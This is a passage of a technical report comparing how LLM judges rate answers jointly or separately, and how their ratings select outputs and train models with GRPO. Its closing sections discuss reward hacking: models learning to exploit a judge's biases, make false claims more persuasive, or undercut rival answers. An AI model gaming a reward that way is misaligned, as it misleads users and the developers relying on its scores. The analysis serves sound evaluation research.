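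That difference may exaggerate the advantage of separate scoring, because a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip but would be useless for selection. In another part of the study, where both answers followed all the instructions equally well, separate scores correctly tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise verdicts tied in only 2% to 7%. But in the Chatbot Arena data discussed earlier, GPT-5 also gave equal scores to many answers that differed in quality.

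Tripathi and colleagues partly answered this objection with a further test, which paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. At first, pairwise judging and separate scoring both usually picked the right answer. When the team made the wrong answer sound more assertive, the accuracy of pairwise judging fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of separate scoring stayed about the same, so it was detecting real differences between the answers despite the change in tone.

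Better judges may be less vulnerable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in the cheap models but none in the frontier models. It recommends testing each judge instead of assuming it has the bias. A simple test for CHOPS could be to rewrite one losing candidate in a more confident tone, leave the rest of the pool unchanged, and count how often the rewritten version wins.

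### Long answers and large pools

*Time to REFLECT* found that judges were less accurate when the verified result had several flawed rivals instead of one. The paper's prompts show the judge one item at a time, and the selection test counted a success when the verified result received the highest score. The judge therefore seems to have scored each candidate independently, so the drop is not evidence that judges struggle with larger pools in one prompt.

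Some drop is expected anyway, because the verified result has to outscore every rival instead of just one. Ties also count as failures in this benchmark. On records of an agent's reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right in 0.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss, most likely because it gave both versions the same score almost every time. The highest accuracies came from judges that compared two versions directly and wrote out their reasoning, so if anything, these results favour comparison.

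Another result from the same benchmark better supports the concern about length. When GPT-5.4 scored an agent's whole record, it detected 37.1% of the planted errors. When it scored only the altered step, given the steps before it, it detected 55.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 24.1% and 55.4%. The second task is easier because the judge doesn't have to find the altered step, and a small error is easy to miss in a long text. A joint call puts several long texts in one prompt.

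The harm from adding a candidate probably depends more on its length than on the number of candidates. GenSelect's accuracy barely changed between groups of 2 and 16, but its judge read summaries of the solutions. A program could also summarize long reports before judging them, but the summaries might leave out the errors the judge needs to see.

### One misreading for the whole pool

In a CHOPS call, the judge interprets the request once and applies that interpretation to every candidate. A misreading can be harmless if it affects them all equally. If the parent asks for two or three sentences and the judge expects two or three paragraphs, all three leap-year answers fail the question about length and their order stays the same. But if the judge misreads "eight-year-old" as "eighteen-year-old", the technical answer looks much better. A bad checklist can distort the comparison in the same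 way.

Separate calls limit each misreading to one candidate, but they aren't clearly safer. If a judge misreads a given request 10% of the time, a joint call applies the wrong standard to all the candidates 10% of the time. With five separate calls and independent errors, the chance that at least one candidate is scored on the wrong standard is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Many of those errors won't change the winner, but some will, because the scores reflect different standards. And if the request is ambiguous, the judge may misread it the same way in every call.

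Repeating the joint call with a fresh checklist protects against random misreadings, and GenSelect improved a little with repeated passes and a vote. If the program also shuffles the candidates each time, the same repeats reduce position bias without extra calls.

### A winner without a score

CHOPS returns only an index, so a program can't reject a winner for falling below a minimum score. It also can't track average quality from month to month or find the requests the model handles worst, both of which independent scores would allow.

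Having the judge score each candidate in the joint call only partly solves the problem, because the scores may depend on the other candidates. A letter that gets an 8 among weak candidates might get a 6 among strong ones.

After CHOPS picks the winner, the judge can score that answer alone in a second call, which restores an absolute check. With five 600-token answers and a 600-token shared prompt, the two calls take 3,600 + 1,200 = 4,800 input tokens, compared with 6,000 for scoring all five separately. The winner's score can still be too generous, which was the original weakness of separate scoring. But applying a threshold is less demanding than selecting a winner, because the score only has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, not the best answer from the second best.

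Labelled examples can help set that threshold. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested ways of assessing research papers against human scores. Comparison did better than absolute ratings, but its advantage disappeared after a correction for where each method placed its scores. The absolute ratings had put the papers in a reasonable order and needed only a better cut-off. This is consistent with the finding that rescaling leaves best-of-N selection unchanged, since rescaling can move a threshold without changing the order of the candidates.

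Another option is to add a fixed reference answer to the pool, one that is just good enough to send. If the judge picks the reference, the program rejects all the candidates. Somebody has to write that answer, so this suits a service that keeps getting the same few kinds of request, such as refund letters.

The same weakness is a problem when a candidate arrives late. To consider a sixth answer, a program could compare it with the previous winner, which would use 1,800 tokens, instead of repeating the joint call with all six, which would use 4,200. This shortcut assumes that the previous winner would still beat the other four with the sixth answer present. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would guarantee that, but the Llama 3 judges sometimes violated it.

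### When the judge wrote the candidates

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* raised the possibility in 2023 under the name "self-enhancement bias" but couldn't establish it. One difficulty is that a model's answers may be better than its rivals', so its verdicts alone may not show whether its preference for them is biased or correct.

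If the judge wrote every candidate, a general preference for its own work can't change the choice. The OSCAR model represents self-preference with a term that equals 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise, so the term is always 0 when one model wrote the whole pool. Self-preference becomes a direct problem in mixed pools, such as when GPT-6.2 judges its own letters alongside letters from Claude and Gemini.

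When one model writes all the candidates, the judge may share its mistakes. If the same model does both jobs and has wrongly learned that leap years come every ten years, it may repeat the error in several candidates, leave the interval out of its checklist, and approve the error when judging. Neither joint comparison nor independent scoring prevents this.

*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) reports a possible example. Small models that read both images and text answered 4,651 exam questions and scored their own chains of reasoning one at a time. About 40% of the chains received the same score, 0.75. Correct chains averaged 0.713 and incorrect ones 0.687, a gap too small to be useful. Compared with a majority vote, choosing answers by these scores left one model's accuracy unchanged at 65.60% and lowered the other's from 81.49% to 81.01%.

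Baxevanakis and Yang attribute the failure to the models recognizing their own work. Their control experiment suggests a more general weakness, because a separately trained reward model, which had not written the answers, didn't significantly beat the majority vote either. It scored 66.05% and 81.40%. Both kinds of judge were small, and neither compared the chains with each other.

The better evidence on CHOPS is the test in which Command A chose among its own answers and still improved on its greedy output. Any errors it missed both when writing and when judging didn't cancel the gain. But GPT-4o measured that gain, so the results would not reveal an error that both models overlook.

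## Can a judge be trained for this, and can its ratings train other models?

Training can make a judge better at comparing a list of answers. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check each of the judge's choices. Ratings from a joint call can also train other models, because one widely used training method uses only the differences between ratings within a group of answers. It is less certain that joint ratings train better models than independent ratings do.

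### DeepSeek-GRM, a trained relative of CHOPS

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from April 2025 that writes its own principles and critiques, reads all the answers in one call and scores each from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call it "pointwise" because each answer gets its own score, but it is a joint judge in this report's sense. CHOPS uses a prompt to get similar behaviour from a general-purpose model.

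They trained it in two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, taught it to write principles and critiques in the right format. Another DeepSeek model judged each training example three times. The team threw out judgments that picked the wrong answer, as well as examples that this model got right all three times, because they were too easy. For some examples, they put the correct choice in the prompt as a hint. This produced more usable judgments, but the critiques sometimes relied on the hint instead of working out the answer. The stage used 186,000 judgments and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

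The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. The judge wrote four judgments of each example. Let Sᵢ be the score it gave to answer i, and let j be the answer that the data mark as best. The reward for the judgment was

+1 if Sⱼ > Sᵢ for every other answer i, and −1 otherwise.

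Suppose candidate 1 is the best of the five drum notes. Scores of 8, 7, 5, 2 and 7 earn the judge +1, while scores of 8, 8, 6, 4 and 8 earn it −1 because candidate 1 only ties for first place. The rule therefore trains the judge not to give several answers the same top score, which often happens when answers are scored independently.

Under this rule, the reward doesn't depend on how the losing answers are ordered or on the size of the winner's lead. Scores of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 earn the same reward as 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Only the training examples with a single answer reward the judge for giving a particular number, so an 8 for a drum note may not mean the same as an 8 for an explanation of leap years.

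Rejective fine-tuning alone brought the judge to an average of 68.8 on four benchmarks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 69.9. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the filtered judgments. Reinforcement learning raised its average from 66.1 to 68.7, which narrowed its gap to the first version from 2.7 points to 1.2.

Seeing more than two answers at once did not obviously make the trained judge less accurate. On questions with more than two answers, it picked the most helpful one 62.3% of the time when it saw them all together, and 62.1% of the time when it compared the best answer with each of the others separately and had to get every pair right. For harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% and 57.5%.

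DeepSeek-GRM was weaker on questions with a correct answer. On one benchmark of such questions, it scored 59.8%, while an ordinary reward model built on the same base model scored 66.7%. DeepSeek-GRM reached 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer, so its main difficulty was probably working out what was right.

### Adding up scores from several passes

A judge that writes new principles on every pass can give different scores each time. Liu and colleagues made use of this variation by running the judge repeatedly and adding up each answer's scores, shuffling the answers before each pass to counter position bias. If candidate 1 gets 8, 7 and 8 while candidate 2 gets 8, 8 and 6, candidate 1 wins by 23 to 22, although the two tied on the first pass.

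They also trained a filter, a separate reward model that uses a judgment's principles and critique to predict whether the judgment is correct. The program adds up only the half of the judgments that the filter rates highest.

| Passes | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled | 67.9 | – |
| 8, sampled | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32, sampled | 71.0 | 72.8 |

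The gain from 67.9 to 71.0 overstates the benefit of repeated passes because the baseline is a single sampled judgment, and sampling makes a single judgment worse. One greedy pass scores 69.9, so 31 additional passes add 1.1 points. Filtering helps more than adding passes, since eight filtered passes beat 32 unfiltered ones. Even using only the judgment that the filter rated highest out of 32 gave 71.5. With CHOPS, though, repeated passes would cancel the saving from a single call.

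Newer judges score higher than DeepSeek-GRM. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge called Mix-GRM on 30,000 examples. It compares two answers at a time and averaged 79.4 on five benchmarks, while a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-GRM averaged 65.2. The two judges have different base models, so training methods explain only part of the gap.

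One version of Mix-GRM learned to cover many principles before giving its verdict, and another learned to solve the task itself first. Both were compared, before reinforcement learning, with a judge trained on ordinary explanations. Covering more principles raised accuracy by 1.1 points on preference and lowered it by 2.0 on correctness. Solving the task first lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on preference and raised it by 0.6 on correctness. A checklist is a way of covering many principles, so it should suit a note to a neighbour better than a maths problem. This agrees with the original results for CHOPS.

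### Learning to pick from a list

A judge can also learn to return only an index, as in CHOPS. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a sixty-fifth the size of Command A. The researchers collected 37,000 maths problems that the model got right less than half the time, sampled its solutions, and checked the answers with a program. Each training prompt contained 2 to 16 solutions. At least one was correct, but no more than half were, so choosing at random would succeed at most half the time. The model was rewarded for naming a correct solution. The researchers also trained a second selector on programming tasks, using software tests to check the solutions.

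The table shows accuracy in percent when choosing among eight answers from the same small model. The first three columns are maths competitions and the last is a programming benchmark.

| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B selector, untrained | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
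| 1.7B selector, trained on code | 57.1 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B selector, trained on maths | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B selector, untrained | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| Perfect selector | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

Without training, the small model chose little better than chance. After training on maths, it nearly matched a model almost five times its size. It also did well on answers from stronger models than the one whose answers it had trained on. Choosing among solutions from Qwen3-8B, it reached 85.8%, 78.3% and 56.3% on the three competitions, nearly the same as Qwen3-8B choosing among its own solutions.

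The lead over majority voting is less impressive. Each competition has 30 problems, so the lead of about 1.7 points on the two AIME contests is about half a problem. The difference was large only on HMMT, where the vote did no better than a randomly chosen answer.

Training helped much less with code. The researchers suggest that software tests give a noisier reward, because a faulty program can pass a short set of tests. They also suggest that programs can differ in more ways than solutions to maths problems. Requests for letters or advice should be harder still, since no program can check those answers.

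### Making the wrong answers to order

*MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of answers to questions about images, using training data made without an answer key. For each question, a model took one good answer and rewrote it to add a plausible flaw, such as an object that isn't in the picture, a missing piece of information or a wrong calculation. The original answer only had to be better than the flawed versions.

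The same method would work for the drum notes. A model could remove the request to stop by nine from candidate 1 and produce a note very like candidate 2. The correct label would then be known for certain, without anyone having to rate the notes.

Each training question had two to four candidates in random order. The judge reasoned about them and then gave the letter of its choice. To teach it to reason at length, Pi and colleagues first fine-tuned it on explanations from a text-only model, which was given a description of the image and a hint about the right choice. Then they used reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for the correct letter and 10% for the correct format.

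The resulting judge has seven billion parameters and was right on 75.5% of the pairs in the VL-RewardBench benchmark, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning alone gave 70.3% and reinforcement learning alone 72.7%. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o came from the general-question and hallucination categories. On reasoning questions the judge did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 61.4% to its 70.5%. This may be because it is easier to plant an invented object in an answer than a subtle error in an argument.

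VL-RewardBench has only two answers per question, but Pi and colleagues also tested the judge on choosing from four. On a set of free-form questions about images, letting the judge choose raised the scores of six models by 3.8 to 7.7 points. This is good evidence that a judge trained on planted flaws can recognise natural ones. Such a judge probably learns less about choosing between two good answers, because its training examples always include a clearly worse answer.

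### Why a scale for one group is enough

Judges can also supply the rewards for training the model that writes the answers. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek also used to train its judge. For each request, the model writes a group of answers and each receives a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

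Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives the advantages for several groups of four.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10, 8, 8, 6 | 8 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 5, 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 10, 5, 5, 4 | 6 | 2.35 | +1.71, −0.43, −0.43, −0.85 |
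| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding a constant to every reward also raises the mean by that constant, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted, and a judge that scores all four answers two points too high does no damage. Scores have to be comparable within the group, but an 8 for one request can mean something different from an 8 for another. Scoring all the answers in one call suits this well, because errors that differ between separate calls don't cancel.

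In the last row, the judge can't tell the answers apart, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether a plan works when executed. If the judge gives every answer in the group the same score, the test alone determines the ranking.

Nearly equal scores can be worse than equal ones when the judge supplies the whole reward. Rewards of 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 give advantages of about +0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a 0.1-point difference, which could easily be noise, into a strong penalty.

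The plain CHOPS output would make a crude reward. If the winner of five gets 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are +2 for the winner and −0.5 for each of the others. A note that nearly won would receive the same penalty as the threat to call the landlord. Scoring every answer in the joint call avoids this.

### Rating a whole group in one call

OpenPipe's *RULER*, released in 2025, uses a judge's ratings to train AI agents. The judge reads all the trajectories for one task, which are records of what an agent did and wrote, in a single call. It explains its view of each trajectory and scores it from 0 to 1. GRPO then uses these scores directly as rewards. If several trajectories begin with the same text, RULER includes that text only once.

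Unlike CHOPS, RULER uses the same general criteria for every task unless the user replaces them. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight trajectories, because very large groups can confuse the judge. It reports that models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written reward functions on three of four tasks. That is encouraging for a tool that needs no labelled data, but OpenPipe was testing its own product, and it compared RULER with hand-written rewards rather than with a judge that scores trajectories separately.

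The gaps between a judge's scores affect GRPO training, so OpenPipe's documentation isn't quite right when it also states that only the ranking matters. In the table above, 8, 6, 6, 4 and 10, 5, 5, 4 have the same ranking, but the two middle answers get an advantage of zero in the first group and a negative advantage in the second.

Some newer systems do remove the gaps between scores. *GOPO* (2026) keeps only the order of the rewards, and reports better results than GRPO on summarizing, chat and following instructions, with fewer training steps. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a judge compare every pair among four agent trajectories, which takes six calls. Each trajectory's reward is its number of wins plus half its ties. By October 2026, RULER had become a baseline, as in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), where GPT-5 mini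 rates six solutions to each problem.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, come closest to testing whether the judge should see the answers together. They trained a ranking model that reads four answers at once and outputs their order. For tasks without a correct answer, the reward for rank r out of R is (R − r)/(R − 1), so four answers get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. They compared their ranking model with two published reward models that score answers separately, and used the rewards from each to train a small Qwen model to write.

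| Reward used in training | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.1 |
| First reward model, scores | 72.9 |
| First reward model, ranks only | 73.6 |
| Second reward model, scores | 73.1 |
| Second reward model, ranks only | 74.7 |
| Joint ranking model | 81.3 |

Replacing scores with ranks, with nothing else changed, added 0.8 and 1.6 points. The joint ranking model added another 6.6 points, but it was also trained on different data. Niu and colleagues built that data for writing tasks from answers by models of different sizes, so the ranking model may simply have learned better what good writing is.

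The maths results make it seem even less likely that joint judging caused the large gap. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO reached an average of 31.3 on seven benchmarks. Adding ranks from separate scores gave 31.9, and adding ranks from the joint model gave 32.1. A correctness check provided most of the training signal, which left less room for either kind of ranking to help. A cleaner experiment would have one judge rate the same answers jointly and separately, train a model on each set of ratings, and compare the two models.

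Joint rating needs fewer calls, which matters more in training than in everyday selection. For a training run with 16,000 requests and eight answers to each, joint rating needs 16,000 calls, scoring each answer separately needs 128,000, and comparing all pairs needs 448,000. Liu and colleagues say that judges that write text are slower than ordinary reward models, which limits their use in large training runs.

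### Independent checklist scores as rewards

The main alternative is to score each answer separately against a checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* trains models this way. The checklist stays fixed for each request, so separate calls at least apply the same criteria to every answer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied how the details affect training. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with weighted criteria. A judge checked each answer against one criterion at a time, and the weighted pass rate became the reward in GRPO. Eight answers and five criteria require 40 judge calls per question.

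They then varied the judge's task and compared the trained models in 16 combinations of model, judge and test. Training on ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion produced a better model than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave better results in seven of eight combinations, even though they made that judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings the researchers checked. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties. When two answers both pass a criterion, a true-or-false judge gives them the same score on it, so GRPO can't use the difference between them to improve the model.

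So a more accurate judge's ratings don't always train a better model. A judge's score on a benchmark of pairs, which Khairi and colleagues used to pick a judge for selection, may therefore be a poor guide for picking one for training.

Judges that gave the verdict before the critique trained the best model in 12 of the 16 combinations, whereas CHOPS puts the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which fits with the advantage being greatest for the three-billion-parameter judge. The finding may not apply to comparing five letters, which needs more thought than checking one criterion.

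Checking all the criteria for one answer in a single call saved money but trained a better model in only 6 of 16 combinations. It produced more ties, and the smaller judge became more lenient, especially with criteria near the start and middle of the list. Each call contained only one answer, so this didn't test joint judging. But it suggests that a small judge does worse when it has to give many verdicts at once, and a joint call with a checklist requires even more verdicts.

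Most of these differences were small. The largest gain from ratings with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, and many others were within the variation between repeated runs.

### When every answer is bad

Suppose all four answers in a group are threats to the neighbour, and an honest judge scores them 5, 3, 3 and 1 out of 10. The mildest threat gets an advantage of +1.41, so training makes it more likely. The best note in a group scored 8, 6, 6 and 4 gets the same advantage.

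This is often harmless. A mild threat is better than a harsh one, and if the model keeps getting milder it may start to write polite notes, which will then win. It is harmful when the best of a bad group wins for a bad reason. If all four explanations of leap years give the wrong interval, the most confident or best-written one will probably come first, and the model will learn to state the error more persuasively. If all four answers help with a dangerous request, the most useful one may win.

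Conversely, the weakest of four excellent notes can get −1.41, and training then makes it less likely even though nothing is wrong with it.

Niu and colleagues limit both effects when a program can check the answers. An incorrect answer's advantage can't rise above 0.001, and a correct answer's can't fall below −0.001. The ranking can still separate one correct solution from another, which is useful because many groups end up all correct or all incorrect. In their ordinary GRPO training, the share of groups with both correct and incorrect answers fell below 40% in the later stages, and the model learned almost nothing from the rest.

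Letters have no such check, but an independent score can partly replace it. RULER lets users add a separate reward for each trajectory to the joint one, but this isn't enough by itself. If all four notes fail the independent check and each loses five points, the equal penalties cancel out. The program instead has to cap the advantage of any answer that fails, as Niu and colleagues do, or leave the whole group out of training. Both options need an absolute standard, which a joint rating doesn't provide.

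### What training does to a flawed judge

A flaw in a judge does more damage in training than in selection, because training changes what the model writes. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a false but impressive claim, and the judge always prefers an answer that has one. With five candidates, at least one contains such a claim 23% of the time, so selection can raise the share of users who see one from 5% to 23%. The share can't go higher without more candidates.

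Now suppose the same judge supplies rewards, and each round of training raises the odds of writing such a claim by 10%. After 50 rounds, the share of answers with a false claim grows from 5% to 86%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism isn't unusual. Training can lead a model to exploit the judge's preferences even if the model has no information about the judge, because answers that happen to match those preferences keep getting rewarded.

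Joint judging may make this worse. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone swayed judges more when they compared answers directly than when they scored each one separately, so a joint reward could teach a model to be assertive. Answers that share a prompt can also affect each other's scores, which separate calls prevent. For example, an answer that claims most other solutions overlook an important point might lower the other answers' scores as well as raise its own. It would take a test to find out whether models learn to do this in practice.

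Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which slows this kind of drift but also real improvement. Liu and colleagues needed a fairly strong penalty even to train their judge, because with weaker ones its performance collapsed on some benchmark categories, including harmlessness. Pi and colleagues' judge wrote longer and longer explanations until some never ended, which they fixed by giving no reward to outputs over a set length. Niu and colleagues sort correct maths solutions by length before applying the reward model's ranking, because reward models tend to favour long answers.

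None of these measures reveals a flaw that nobody has thought of. Finding one requires an evaluator that played no part in training, ideally people or a judge from another model family. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B only for the final evaluation, which is better than reusing a training judge. But one of their two training judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, so a model that had learned to exploit a preference shared by both would still have scored well.
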